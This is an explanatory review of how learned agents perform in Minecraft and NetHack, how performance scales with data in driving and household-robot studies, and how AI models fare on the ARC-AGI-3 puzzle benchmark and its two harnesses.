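Baker and colleagues described such tasks as impossible to learn from scratch by reinforcement learning. DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds that way the following year, though in an easier setting. It received an exact count of every item it carried, used single actions for crafting instead of dragging items with a mouse, and didn't have to hold a key down for long to break a block. It also earned a reward for each of twelve items on the way to a diamond, which partly made up for its looking only a short way ahead. All ten trained agents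 found at least one diamond within 100 million steps of play, or about 1,400 hours each. Training each agent took nine days on one graphics processor, while VPT's reinforcement learning took the same time on 720.

All ten DreamerV3 agents found diamonds in Minecraft, but even at the end of training they did so in only 0.4% of games. Whether DreamerV3 solved the problem therefore depends on whether success is measured per agent or per game.

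| System | Experience | Sees and controls | Test game | Games with a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, imitation only | 270,000 hours of labelled video | screen; mouse and keyboard | 60 minutes | none in 1,000 |
| DreamerV3 | 1,400 hours of its own play | small image and item counts; simplified crafting | 30 minutes | 0.4% |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours of recorded human play | screen; mouse and keyboard | 60 minutes | 0.7% |

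The difference between 0.4% and 0.7% means little, since almost everything else in those two rows differs. Dreamer 4's seven successes in 1,000 games are also compatible with a true rate between about 0.3% and 1.4%.

### What prediction added in Dreamer 4

Dreamer 4, which Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2025, learned Minecraft only from the contractors' recordings, without playing the game. This is closer to the position of a robot that can't safely practise by trial and error. The researchers trained a two-billion-parameter world model on the recordings, taught it to imitate the useful parts, and then let the policy practise inside the model.

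They compared this with simpler methods on the same recordings. Each percentage is the share of 1,000 games in which an agent obtained the item.

| Method | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from scratch | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Imitation, starting from Gemma 3 (a general vision-language model) | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Imitation, starting from the world model | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
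| The same, plus practice in imagination | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

The third row is good evidence that learning to predict produces a representation useful for deciding. The world model was trained on all the recordings, not just the useful parts, but the extra data probably doesn't explain its better result, since Gemma 3 was trained on far more data and did worse. Practice in imagination then helped most with the items that take longest to reach.

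A person still had to supply the plan. During the tests, a fixed list of 25 instructions guided the agent, starting with mining ten logs, crafting twenty planks, and crafting and placing a table, and ending with mining diamonds. When the researchers trained the imitating agent in the third row without any such tasks, its success rate for iron pickaxes fell from 16.9% to 0.1%. Dreamer 4 therefore carried out steps well, but the table doesn't show whether it could have worked out the steps itself.

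Dreamer 4 fails mostly at the last step, finding a diamond. It found one in only about one in forty of the games in which it made an iron pickaxe, although on average it had more than 45 minutes left to look. Diamonds lie out of sight underground, and the model's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds. An agent that can't remember where it has already dug will probably search badly, though the experiment doesn't isolate this cause.

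Hafner and colleagues also had a person attempt 16 tasks inside the world model, which generated the picture in response to each key press. The player completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model, which tended to fill in large buildings after the player had placed a few blocks. Dreamer 4's model still sometimes blurred inventory items or changed them into other items, which matters because much of Minecraft involves collecting items.

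Another experiment comes closer to testing coverage. Minecraft's ordinary landscape, the Overworld, connects to a region of lava and red rock called the Nether and another called the End. The researchers trained a model on video from all three but gave it key presses only for the Overworld. What it learned about actions carried over to the other two regions, where its predictions of what each key press would do achieved 76% to 80% of the improvement that a full set of key presses would have brought. But a model trained without any video of the Nether generated poor pictures of it, so knowledge of the surroundings had to come from data. The experiment tested only the generated pictures, not whether an agent would make good decisions in the Nether.

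### Many games, one keyboard

VPT and the Dreamer agents learned Minecraft without training on other games. ByteDance's *Game-TARS* (2025) tests whether experience of other games helps. It trains a vision-language model on more than 500 billion tokens, including data from about 20,000 hours of people playing games. The model plays every game with the same actions (moving the mouse, clicking and pressing keys) so that it can apply what it learns in one game to another.

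This common format performed worse than a more specialised one when data were scarce, and helped only at scale. Training on 200 billion more tokens from other games raised success on Minecraft tasks from 42% to 65%, and adding images, text and records of other computer work raised it to 72%. The gain from other games is probably the clearest evidence in this field that more varied data improve decisions in a world as large as Minecraft.

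However, the tasks are short: the researchers set up each of more than 800 starting situations so that a player could finish within 600 steps, or a minute at most. Finding a diamond from nothing takes forty times as many steps. The best version succeeded 55% of the time on tasks that use menus, 66% in combat, and 72% on tasks of exploring and handling objects, where the best earlier agent succeeded 42% of the time.

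The training also showed that overall accuracy in predicting human actions was misleading, because the decisions that matter are rare. A human player repeats the previous action in more than 90% of steps. An ordinary training method predicted human actions with 59% accuracy overall, but only 12% when the player changed actions. When the researchers gave repeated actions less weight, overall accuracy fell to 47%, but accuracy at the changes rose to 39%, and the agent played better.

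Extra computation during play helped only in moderation. The agent completed 55% of Minecraft tasks with no written reasoning and 63% when it reasoned only at selected moments. When it reasoned before every action, it completed 45%, partly because it would stop after wrongly reasoning that it had already reached the goal.

Game-TARS beat human newcomers in two of four browser games absent from its training and came fairly close in the other two. The comparison used its best result from at least five attempts, some games lasted only 20 seconds, and the researchers paused the game while the model computed. Game-TARS evidently transferred what it had learned about how games tend to respond to a keyboard, but the results don't show that it can carry out long plans.

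### Killing the Ender Dragon

Agents built on general language models have since progressed much further in Minecraft. Reaching the game's final opponent, a dragon, requires finding diamonds or other resources, travelling through the Nether, locating a hidden fortress and winning a fight. One of the most ambitious goals in MineDojo, a 2022 collection of Minecraft tasks, was to kill the dragon after starting empty-handed in a new world.

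*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) reports a win by several agents running on Google's newest model. The session cost between $810 and $1,620, which includes an agent that only observed and a day of activity after the win. The paper also mentions two hobbyist projects in which AI killed the dragon. In one, a single Claude Opus 5 agent played using 37 high-level Minecraft tools. In the other, one model planned and another chose actions in a fixed world on the Peaceful setting.

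A win in one session shows that an agent can complete the task but not how often it would succeed. The *harness*, the software that feeds the model observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions, also affects what a win means. A tool that can walk to a named place or fetch a named item by itself spares the model thousands of key presses and many decisions. Such a win is still a large advance, because a few years earlier the best agents could barely reach a diamond.

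*EviCraft* (2026) shows more clearly where such agents get stuck. It tested several of them in ten matched worlds under two conditions. In the harder condition, three cheaper "Flash" models made an iron pickaxe in 82% to 92% of runs but found a diamond in only 32% to 40%. They obtained obsidian, which is needed for the usual way into the Nether, in at most 4% of runs. In the easier condition, 76% to 94% of runs found a diamond.

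The agents did worse when they needed something they couldn't see. Doubling the time limit to two hours (144,000 game ticks) raised one model's diamond rate from 32% to 46%, but its obsidian rate stayed at 2%. Stronger models got further before they stalled. Dreamer 4 works quite differently but had the same trouble with hidden diamonds. This suggests that searching a place for something unseen is hard in itself, not just for one design.

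Small mistakes can also ruin a run. *MineExplorer* (2026), a test of exploration, describes Claude Opus 4.6 trying to mine coal to trade to a villager for a helmet. About two seconds in, the model struck the coal right in front of it but failed to collect it, walked off anyway, and got lost.

### The dispute over NetHack

NetHack is in some ways harsher than Minecraft. The player descends through a dungeon full of monsters, traps and unidentified objects, and death ends the game for good. *AutoMem* (2026) reports that there are more than 200 possible actions and that each game lasts between 10,000 and 100,000 steps, with the dungeon, monsters and items newly generated every time.

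Hand-written programs long outperformed learned agents. At a 2021 NetHack competition, all the top agents relied on rules that people had written, and a bot called AutoAscend won. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024) explains that AutoAscend reads the screen carefully, keeps its own record of everything important, and stays on the first level of the dungeon until its character reaches experience level 8. AutoAscend fits the pattern Lighthill described, since its programmers had decided what it should track.

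Two papers from 2023 appear to disagree about whether more scale would let learning catch up. *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (Tuyls et al., 2023) found that networks' average score in the game rose smoothly as they got better at imitating expert play, which suggests that more computation should keep producing better players. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg et al., 2023) concluded that scaling alone would not be enough to match the best hand-written bot.

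Tuyls and colleagues related the average score to the error in predicting the expert's actions, while Piterbarg and colleagues also examined how long agents survived and how deep they went. Most games by the latter's neural agents ended on the first level, where the agents rarely lasted as long as AutoAscend did. None of the kinds of neural agent they tested came close to AutoAscend's progress in the second part of its strategy, the rapid descent.

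An agent's average score can climb steadily even if it never becomes strong enough to leave the first level, because surviving a little longer there lets it kill more monsters and earn more points. A smooth curve is therefore good evidence that imitation keeps improving, but weak evidence that agents will learn to descend at a practical scale. Piterbarg and colleagues found that agents survived longer and descended more often when their networks were organised around AutoAscend's separate strategies. So the pessimistic conclusion applies to scaling one kind of imitation, and doesn't rule out learning by other means.

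Imitation is also harder here because the bot AutoAscend chooses its actions using an internal record of the game so far, while the model trained to imitate it receives only the screen and the action. The model has to infer what that record contained.

Language-model agents work differently because they can draw on what people have written about NetHack. Researchers usually score them with BALROG, a collection of games for testing such models. According to *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), BALROG's NetHack measure takes the dungeon level and experience level the agent reached and looks up, in records of human games, how often people who got that far went on to win. A score of 2% means that about 2% of human players who got as far as the agent eventually won, not that the agent wins 2% of its games. An agent that stays on the first level without gaining experience scores zero however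 long it survives, so the measure avoids the weakness of an average score.

Here too, the harness handles part of the task, turning the screen into written descriptions and a map made of text characters. The instructions in *PRO-LONG* (2026), which studies memory for long tasks, list the available actions and advise the agent to look for stairs to the next level. In the simplest set-up that *AutoMem* uses for comparison, the model receives only its 16 most recent observations, less than 0.2% of even a short game. An agent that has extensive knowledge of NetHack can still lose track of which corridors it has explored, so both papers concentrate on giving models better notes. A low score in such a set-up reflects the quality of the notes as much as the model's ability.

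### Where the openness stops

In these games, unlike in chess, much of the world is hidden, every map is new, and success can depend on something the player did half an hour earlier. Minecraft has more than 350 recipes and about 30 kinds of creature, so an agent encounters combinations it was never shown. An agent that gets a diamond in a new world has handled a situation that was not in its training, if only in its details.

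However, the kinds of things an agent can encounter in Minecraft are fixed. Every new world has the same blocks and recipes, with diamonds at the same depths, so once an agent has learned how worlds differ, little else can change. None of the results above comes from a game whose rules changed without warning, as they did in SAIL-ON, and Dreamer 4's model only predicted images in the Nether.

Minecraft and NetHack are also among the best-documented games. Players have written guides to almost every item and recorded many years of video, and a large language model's training data will include much of the written material. That advantage is legitimate, and people use guides too, but a win then shows how well an agent can use existing knowledge more than whether it could have discovered that knowledge. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules players have to discover, tests the ability to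 discover more directly.

People also choose the agent's goal. DreamerV3 had twelve rewards and Dreamer 4 had 25 instructions, and even defeating the dragon is a goal that comes with the game. A courier's instructions are far less complete, and a robot that spoils a parcel can't start again in a new world as a game agent can.

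## How performance grows with data in text, driving and robot tasks

A game agent can practise for as long as its designers will pay for computers. Data about driving or housework are harder to get, because people usually have to drive the car or demonstrate the task. Before paying for ten times as much data, a company can use a scaling law to estimate how much its robot would improve.

### Fitting a scaling law

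Researchers train several copies of a model on different amounts of data, measure each copy's error on examples it hasn't seen, and look for a formula that fits the results. The usual choice is a power law,

E = a × D^−α,

where E is the error, D is the number of training examples, and a and α are constants that the researchers adjust to fit. Taking logarithms turns this into log E = log a − α log D, a straight line with slope −α. Researchers therefore plot both quantities on logarithmic scales, draw the best straight line through the points, and extend it to forecast the error with more data.

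Suppose a delivery robot mishandles 16% of parcels after 1,000 practice deliveries, and α is 0.25. Each halving of the error takes 2^(1/0.25) = 16 times as much data.

| Practice deliveries | Parcels mishandled |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16% |
| 16,000 | 8% |
| 256,000 | 4% |
| about 4.1 million | 2% |
| about 66 million | 1% |

If α were 0.5, each halving would take only four times as much data, and the robot would reach 1% after 256,000 deliveries. If α were 0.1, even the first halving would take about a million deliveries.

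Researchers often add a constant, E∞, to the formula, giving E = a × D^−α + E∞, because some errors remain however much data the model gets. The outcome may be partly random, or the model may lack a fact it needs. Over a small range of dataset sizes, curves with and without the constant can look almost identical but lead to very different forecasts for much larger datasets.

### Why a smooth curve can hide a rare failure

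Suppose one parcel in 10,000 contains insulin, and the robot always leaves those parcels in the sun. If it mishandles 1% of all other parcels, its overall error rate is 1.0099%. Learning to handle insulin as well as everything else would lower the rate to 1%, a difference too small to notice on a graph. The robot's error could therefore fall smoothly from 16% to about 1% without any improvement on insulin.

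More data help with rare cases in proportion to how often they occur. A thousand deliveries would probably include no insulin, while a million would include about 100 parcels of it. But if the company collected all its data in winter, none of those parcels would spoil in the sun, and another billion winter deliveries wouldn't help. Testing the robot on more winter deliveries wouldn't reveal the problem either.

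An average can also leave out what people care about, such as whether a NetHack agent ever gets past the first level.

### Predicting what happens next in text

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models as world models for text environments. The model reads an agent's past actions and the environment's replies, then predicts the reply to the agent's next action. For example, if the agent opens a drawer, the model has to write what is inside.

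Three of the environments follow fixed rules: ALFWorld (household tasks), SciWorld (science experiments) and TextWorld (text adventures). The other two are more open-ended. WebShop imitates an online shop, and StableToolBench imitates the replies of many different software tools. The researchers varied the training data from 1,000 to 160,000 trajectories, where a trajectory is a record of one attempt at a task. (In StableToolBench, it is a single exchange.)

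The table gives results for a model with seven billion parameters. The last column reports a test of longer plans. An agent completes a task inside the world model, and the researchers then replay its actions in the real environment. They divide the replays' success rate by the agent's usual success rate in that environment, so a score of 1 means plans made inside the model work as well as ordinary play.

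| Environment | Benefit from more trajectories | Next reply exactly right | Plans that still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | levels off near 20,000 | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | levels off near 20,000 | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | levels off near 20,000 | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | continues to about 70,000 | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | still growing at 160,000 | 48.9% | not tested |

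Model size had a similar effect. In the three rule-based environments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters did nearly as well as larger ones, while in the two open-ended environments accuracy kept rising with size. Li and colleagues explain both results by how varied the environments' replies are. A few rules determine what happens when someone opens a drawer in ALFWorld, and a small model can learn them from modest data. The software tools in StableToolBench return many rare forms of reply and combine in many ways, so a model keeps encountering new cases.

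This explanation is plausible, but the researchers collected about 70,000 WebShop trajectories in all, so accuracy may have stopped rising there only because the data ran out.

Predicting single replies well also doesn't guarantee good plans. The model predicted replies less accurately in TextWorld than in WebShop, yet its TextWorld plans worked far more reliably. One reason is that a correct TextWorld reply counts as an error if it is worded differently. In WebShop, the model has to guess which products a search will return, and the rest of the plan may depend on a product that doesn't exist. When the researchers gave the model real search results to start from, the ratio for one agent, GPT-4o, rose from 0.56 to nearly 1, evidently with much less effort than training on thousands more shopping trips.

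The variety of the data mattered here too. Most of the trajectories came from GPT-4o, a fairly competent agent, and the world model was less reliable for weaker agents, which act in unusual ways. In SciWorld, the researchers compared training on 4,000 trajectories from GPT-4o with training on 1,000 from each of four agents. The mixed data raised the average ratio for four other agents, absent from both sets, from 0.83 to 0.91. Among these, the ratio for GPT-4o mini, a weaker agent, rose from 0.49 to 0.81, but the ratio for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell.

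A model trained on ALFWorld also remained accurate when researchers changed the layout or added new types of room. This is evidence of coverage, but the rules for opening drawers and moving objects stayed the same.

### Half a million hours of driving

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar study at Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. The study used 447,000 hours of human driving, covering 5.6 million miles. The model receives the last five seconds of traffic as a list of positions, speeds, sizes, road lines and traffic-light states. It predicts how eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds.

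A fixed amount of training computation can pay for a large model that sees few examples or a small model that sees many. To find the best balance, the researchers trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, at seven levels of computation. At each level, they plotted the *loss*, the measure of prediction error that training reduces, against model size. Models that were too small or too large did badly, so the points formed a U-shape, and its lowest point gave the best size. Power laws fitted to these seven best points gave

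N ∝ C^0.63 and D ∝ C^0.44,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training examples and C the amount of computation. The uncertainties are 0.08 and 0.06. With ten times as much computation, the best model would therefore be about 4.3 times as large and see about 2.8 times as many examples. These exponents show how to divide computation between size and data, and they don't show how quickly driving improves.

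The best driving models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same amount of computation, and they needed correspondingly more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a training set with enough examples of anything else must also include a great many of driving straight ahead. They also suspect that driving requires less stored knowledge than language.

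A power law with a floor fitted the loss much better than one without. The floor may reflect real unpredictability, since nobody can be certain which way a cyclist will turn. The researchers suspect simpler causes, including too little data, overlapping examples and the model's limited input. For example, the model receives a pedestrian as a moving box, which leaves out hand signals. If such missing information causes much of the floor, more hours of the same data won't remove it, and engineers will have to give the model richer inputs.

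### When the model's mistakes have consequences

The loss and most other common measures come from *open-loop* tests, which compare a model's predictions with a recording. If the model steers slightly too far left, the recording continues unchanged. In a *closed-loop* test, the car moves where the model steers it, and the next decision starts from there. Small errors can accumulate until the car is in a position that no human driver in the training data would have reached, which can confuse the model, much as a forced turn confused the taxi model in Manhattan.

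Baniodeh and colleagues therefore gave their models brief extra training to follow a route and tested them in a simulator. Each scenario lasted 30 seconds and required 300 decisions, one every tenth of a second. For each decision, the program generated 128 possible paths, chose one close to the others with some preference for making progress, and followed it until the next decision. Some of the other road users were replayed recordings, and others were simulated drivers that could react to the car. The researchers also adjusted the preference for progress so that every model drove about equally assertively, since a timid model might look safer just because it went more slowly.

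The number of failed scenarios fell as training computation rose, in roughly the same way as the loss. This study changed only the scale of one design, and within that design open-loop results were informative about closed-loop driving. Earlier studies, which compared models with different designs, had often found that open-loop scores predicted closed-loop driving poorly.

This is fairly good evidence that scaling makes the models better drivers, but the form of the improvement is uncertain. The researchers caution that their experiments cover too small a range of computation to establish a power law for the driving measures. For the distance between predicted and actual paths, a parabola fitted the points better than a power law. A failure meant either a collision or travelling significantly more or less far along the route than the human driver. The failure total therefore isn't a measure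 of crashes, and it could fall mainly because the models stopped driving too slowly.

An event that happens once every million miles would appear only about five or six times in 5.6 million miles. The researchers chose varied and interesting simulated scenarios, which helps, but they could choose only from situations they had recorded or knew how to simulate. Crash records from driverless cars on public roads are a more direct test of performance in rare events.

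Two other experiments looked for ways to improve the predictions with less compute. In one, the researchers had models generate more possible paths, from 8 up to 1,024, before grouping them into a few likely ones. With enough extra paths, a small model could match a larger one, but beyond some point using the larger model took less compute. Training and test-time compute could be traded in a similar way in Hex, but here extra test-time compute stopped helping sooner for small models.

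In the other experiment, they trained models only on the movements of other road users and tested them on Waymo's own car. Ten miles of watching others helped about as much as two or three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's drivers. This could make it easier to collect data in new cities, though all the observations came from Waymo's sensors.

### Thirty-two bottles in thirty-two places

Robots that handle objects have far less data, so it matters more which data people collect. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, by Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), tested this with more than 40,000 human demonstrations and 15,000 attempts by a robot. People recorded the demonstrations with hand-held grippers. In one task, the robot picks up a bottle, pours from it into a mug and puts the bottle on a coaster. The cap stayed on during tests, so no water came out. In the other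 task, the robot places a computer mouse on a mouse pad.

The researchers collected about 110 usable demonstrations in each of 32 places, with different objects in each, then trained robots on different portions of the data. They tested every robot in eight new places with new objects and scored its performance on each step from 0 to 1. The robot in each row of the table learned from about 450 demonstrations in total.

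| Training places | Demonstrations in each | Pouring score | Mouse score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 110 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 8 | about 55 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 16 | about 28 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 32 | about 14 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

With the same number of demonstrations, spreading them over more places more than doubled the mouse score. Adding demonstrations in the same places helped much less. With 32 places, increasing the demonstrations from about 900 to about 3,600 raised the pouring score only from 0.84 to 0.88 and the mouse score only from 0.87 to 0.92. In another experiment, with 64 sets of objects in 16 places, both scores stopped improving at around 800 demonstrations and were slightly lower at 6,400.

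Lin, Hu and colleagues conclude that people collecting robot training data should visit as many places as possible, use one new object in each, and record about 50 demonstrations there. They tested this on two new tasks. Four people collected the data in one afternoon, and in new places the robots then succeeded in 87.5% of attempts to fold a towel and 90% of attempts to unplug a charger.

The small number of places was enough partly because the robot already had a good visual representation, which its vision network had learned from a large collection of images before the robot was trained on any demonstrations. On pouring, the robot scored 0.90 with this network and 0.03 with one of the same design that hadn't learned from those images. Enlarging the vision network raised the score from 0.66 to 0.81 and then to 0.90, while enlarging the part that produces movements didn't help. Recognising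 a new bottle on a new table seems to have been harder for the robot than working out how to move its arm.

The researchers also fitted power laws to the shortfall from a perfect score. For the mouse task, they forecast that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 places, about 37 times as many as they had visited. Their scores imply an α of about 0.68, so each halving of the shortfall would take about 2.8 times as many places. But the fit uses only six points, which don't follow the line closely. Going from one place to two reduced the shortfall only from 0.88 to 0.85, while going from 16 to 32 reduced it from 0.21 to 0.08. If that faster progress continued, reaching 0.99 would take far fewer places than forecast. If the shortfall has a floor above 0.01, more places would never raise the score to 0.99, and the researchers acknowledge that six points are too few to estimate a floor.

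The averages also hide differences between places. The pouring robot succeeded in 85% of attempts overall, but it succeeded every time in four of the eight test places and only 40% of the time in another. These rates are rough because there were only a few attempts in each place.

The average difference between the robot's chosen movements and a person's is even easier to calculate, as it doesn't require running the robot, but it was less reliable still. One shortcut in training the vision network gave a smaller average difference than full training (0.0049 compared with 0.0060), but the resulting robot scored only 0.72, compared with 0.90 after full training. A robot can stay close to the human movements nearly all the time and still miss the bottle when it closes its gripper.

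### Cleaning kitchens the robot has never seen

Physical Intelligence, an American robotics start-up, has tested much longer tasks. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that controls a wheeled robot with two arms. Given a general instruction such as "put the dishes in the sink", the model first writes a smaller step, such as picking up a plate, and then produces the movements for that step.

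The training data include only about 400 hours of such robots doing housework, from about 100 homes. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including other kinds of robot, laboratory tasks, and pictures and text from the web. The researchers tested the robot in the kitchens and bedrooms of three real homes that were not in the training data. It consistently put away items, dishes and laundry in tasks lasting roughly two to five minutes.

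To measure how the number of homes affects performance, the researchers trained models on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations and tested them in mock homes. They used the same number of distinct wheeled-robot examples for each model, to separate the effect of variety from that of the amount of data. Performance generally improved with more locations. The model trained on 104 locations performed about as well as one trained on data from the test homes themselves, so working in an unfamiliar home was no longer an important handicap.

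This is among the strongest evidence of coverage for a learned policy outside games, but the result depended on the other data. When the researchers trained only on data from wheeled robots doing housework, performance was significantly worse, even for a model trained in the test homes. The web data made little difference to ordinary cleaning but helped the robot pick up kinds of objects that were absent from the robot data. These objects remained harder to pick up, and performance on them improved more slowly as the number of locations grew.

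Although the robot did as well as one that knew the home, it wasn't reliable. It had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, its arm sometimes blocked its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe, and it sometimes opened and closed a drawer repeatedly while putting things away. Black and colleagues say it is infeasible to cover the plausible situations in a task like cleaning a kitchen just by collecting more robot data, so they transfer knowledge from more kinds of data.

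Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the company's newer model, introduced in April 2026, can follow new instructions and do tasks that were not in its training data. For example, it used unfamiliar kitchen appliances and folded laundry with a robot for which it had no laundry-folding examples. The company calls these results the first signs of "compositional generalization", meaning that the model recombines skills it learned in different tasks. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the company credits its training method more than the model's design.

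If these results hold up, they go beyond those of π0.5, because the tasks were new as well as the rooms. But the developer ran the tests itself, and examples of success don't show how reliable the robot would be for somebody else.

### Coverage of what the researchers varied

Whether these curves measure coverage depends on what the researchers increased and where they tested the models. Waymo's researchers mostly added computation and more driving data from the same fleet, then tested the models on recordings from that fleet, so their loss curve mainly measures performance on similar driving. The robot researchers added training locations and tested in new ones, so their curves do measure coverage, at least of new places and objects.

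That coverage extends only to the kinds of difference the researchers sampled. Lin, Hu and colleagues advised the people collecting demonstrations to avoid having moving objects in the camera's view. A robot trained this way might cope with a cat walking across the table, but its score of 0.92 is little evidence that it would. Extending the trend line to 1,191 places wouldn't help, because collectors following the same advice would avoid moving objects there too.

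A good argument for scaling is that something surprising in one dataset is often ordinary in a larger and more varied one. Cats, for example, are common in web data, and π0.5 did better with unfamiliar objects because of what it had learned from such data. But the argument depends more on the variety of the data than on the amount, and none of these studies measured how much variety an open environment requires.

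A model trained on the web can probably read a handwritten note about a wasps' nest. It is less clear whether a delivery robot using this model would notice the note while carrying a parcel, or go round the side of the house because of it. Web pages rarely record that kind of decision, and such notes are so uncommon that ignoring them would barely change the robot's average error.

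## Tests in unfamiliar environments: ARC-AGI-3

Driving models and household robots are trained on their tasks before they are tested, even if the test uses new streets or kitchens. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark whose designers tried to make such training useless. It consists of 135 small puzzle games. The player, human or AI, gets no instructions and must work out both the rules and the goal.

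### Games without instructions

On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, and takes one action. Some games are played with a few keys, some by clicking any cell, and some with both. Nothing moves until the player acts. There are 16^4,096 (about 10^4,932) possible grids, though any one game shows only a tiny fraction of them.

In ls20, one of the 25 public games, the player carries a symbol through a maze and has to change it until it matches the one at the exit. According to Rudakov, Shock and Cowley's *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), the second level adds objects that refill a limited supply of moves, the third makes the symbol's colour matter, and the eighth hides part of the board. Players get no notice of these additions, which makes them similar to the novelties in SAIL-ON, but milder because the old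 rules still hold.

The designers let the games rely only on knowledge they expect everyone to have, such as that objects persist, that shapes have an inside and an outside, and that things fall. They left out letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions like green for "go". They also checked that the games differed, treating two as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

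Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter. When the foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten testers solved each one, but many people failed at some of the games.

The score for a level is

(h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the number that a typical successful tester needed. If the person took 10 actions and the agent took 100, the agent scores 1%. If the agent took 20, it scores 25%. The score for one level can't exceed 115%, and later levels count for more. Thinking and running code cost nothing, so an agent can search through as many imagined moves as it likes if it has a model to search in.

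The average of these scores doesn't show how an agent failed. An agent could score 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline, or by matching people on most levels and getting stuck on the rest. People don't average 100% either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

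### Screening out lucky play

Winning a game is weak evidence of understanding if random key presses can do it. The designers therefore ran random players for up to a million steps and required that they beat no level after the first. They also had a program map each level as a graph, with one node for each distinct state and an arrow for each action. Even an incomplete graph gives limits on the chance that random play will win. The designers set the threshold at one win in 10,000 attempts.

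They were more lenient about opening levels, which serve as tutorials. Random play wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 attempts.

How far brute-force search can go depends heavily on the controls. With four keys, there are 4^10, or about 10^6, sequences of ten actions, which a computer can check in moments if it has a simulator. If each action is instead a click on one of 4,096 cells, there are about 10^36 sequences. Most clicks do nothing, or do the same thing as a click on the neighbouring cell, so a program can avoid nearly all of the search if it can identify which clicks are worth trying.

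### Exploring the preview without learning

Rudakov and colleagues wrote a program that explores in this way without learning anything from data. They tested it on the six games of a preview that the foundation released in 2025. The program

1. divides the picture into patches of a single colour and treats each patch as one thing to click;
2. hides the status bar;
3. ranks the patches by size, shape and colour, so that it clicks likely buttons first;
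4. keeps a graph of the states it has seen and the actions it has tried, and when it runs out of promising actions, walks to the nearest state that still has one.

The status bar counts down the remaining moves. If the program didn't hide it, the same board would look like a new state on every turn, and the program would never recognise a place it had already been. Hiding the bar merges these states, as it should under the theory, but here the programmers decided what to ignore.

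In five eight-hour runs, the program solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels. With a limit of 4,000 actions per game, it solved 10 levels in the three private games. Random play solved six, and an agent that used the language model GPT-4.1 to write code for playing the games solved five. The agent's score suggests that GPT-4.1 understood very little about the games, but it was not a reasoning model and is now several generations old.

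The explorer got stuck at the third level of ls20 and the sixth level of a game called ft09, where there were too many states to visit. It also relies on seeing the whole board and on each action always having the same effect in the same state.

StochasticGoose, which won the preview competition, trained a small network during play to predict which actions would change the picture, then concentrated on those. It completed 18 private levels. The graph explorer came third with 12, but a bug had made it repeat actions that reset the game, and a corrected version solved 16. Learning therefore helped only slightly in the preview, where agents had up to 96,000 actions for a game. The full benchmark squares its score, so an agent that explored that much would get almost no credit.

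### Verified scores in 2026

The foundation, also called ARC Prize, tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games that it doesn't publish. At the launch in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for these two later models, and uses 160 recordings of play on the public games to explain them. AI coding agents compared the models' reasoning with written solutions, and a person checked the findings.

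The models usually noticed what an action did but failed to turn it into a rule they could plan with. In one game, Opus 4.7 learned by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never worked out that it should turn the container and then dip it to copy the pattern in the corner. The models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated the game ls20 as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks.

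Opus 4.7 finished the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions using a false theory, that a click teleported its character. The theory was good enough for that level because the level was forgiving. The second level required pushing objects, and the model never recovered. As in the insulin problem, the error did no harm until the situation changed.

Scores then rose quickly. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reported 62.7% for Astra, OpenAI's newest model. The best verified score had risen more than a hundredfold in six months, on games that the models' developers had not seen. On the same day, ARC Prize also reported that Astra scored 99.9% on the same games with different software around the model.

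### What a model may remember between moves

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from two harnesses. The *Standard harness* gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward any notes the model writes in its replies. The *Provider Adapter harness* uses the memory features that the model's developer built for it. It also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that the model can continue.

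OpenAI had argued for the second approach in July. It was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had finished Pokémon FireRed, did so badly on small puzzles. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, which is enough for about 42 grids of 4,096 cells at one character per cell.

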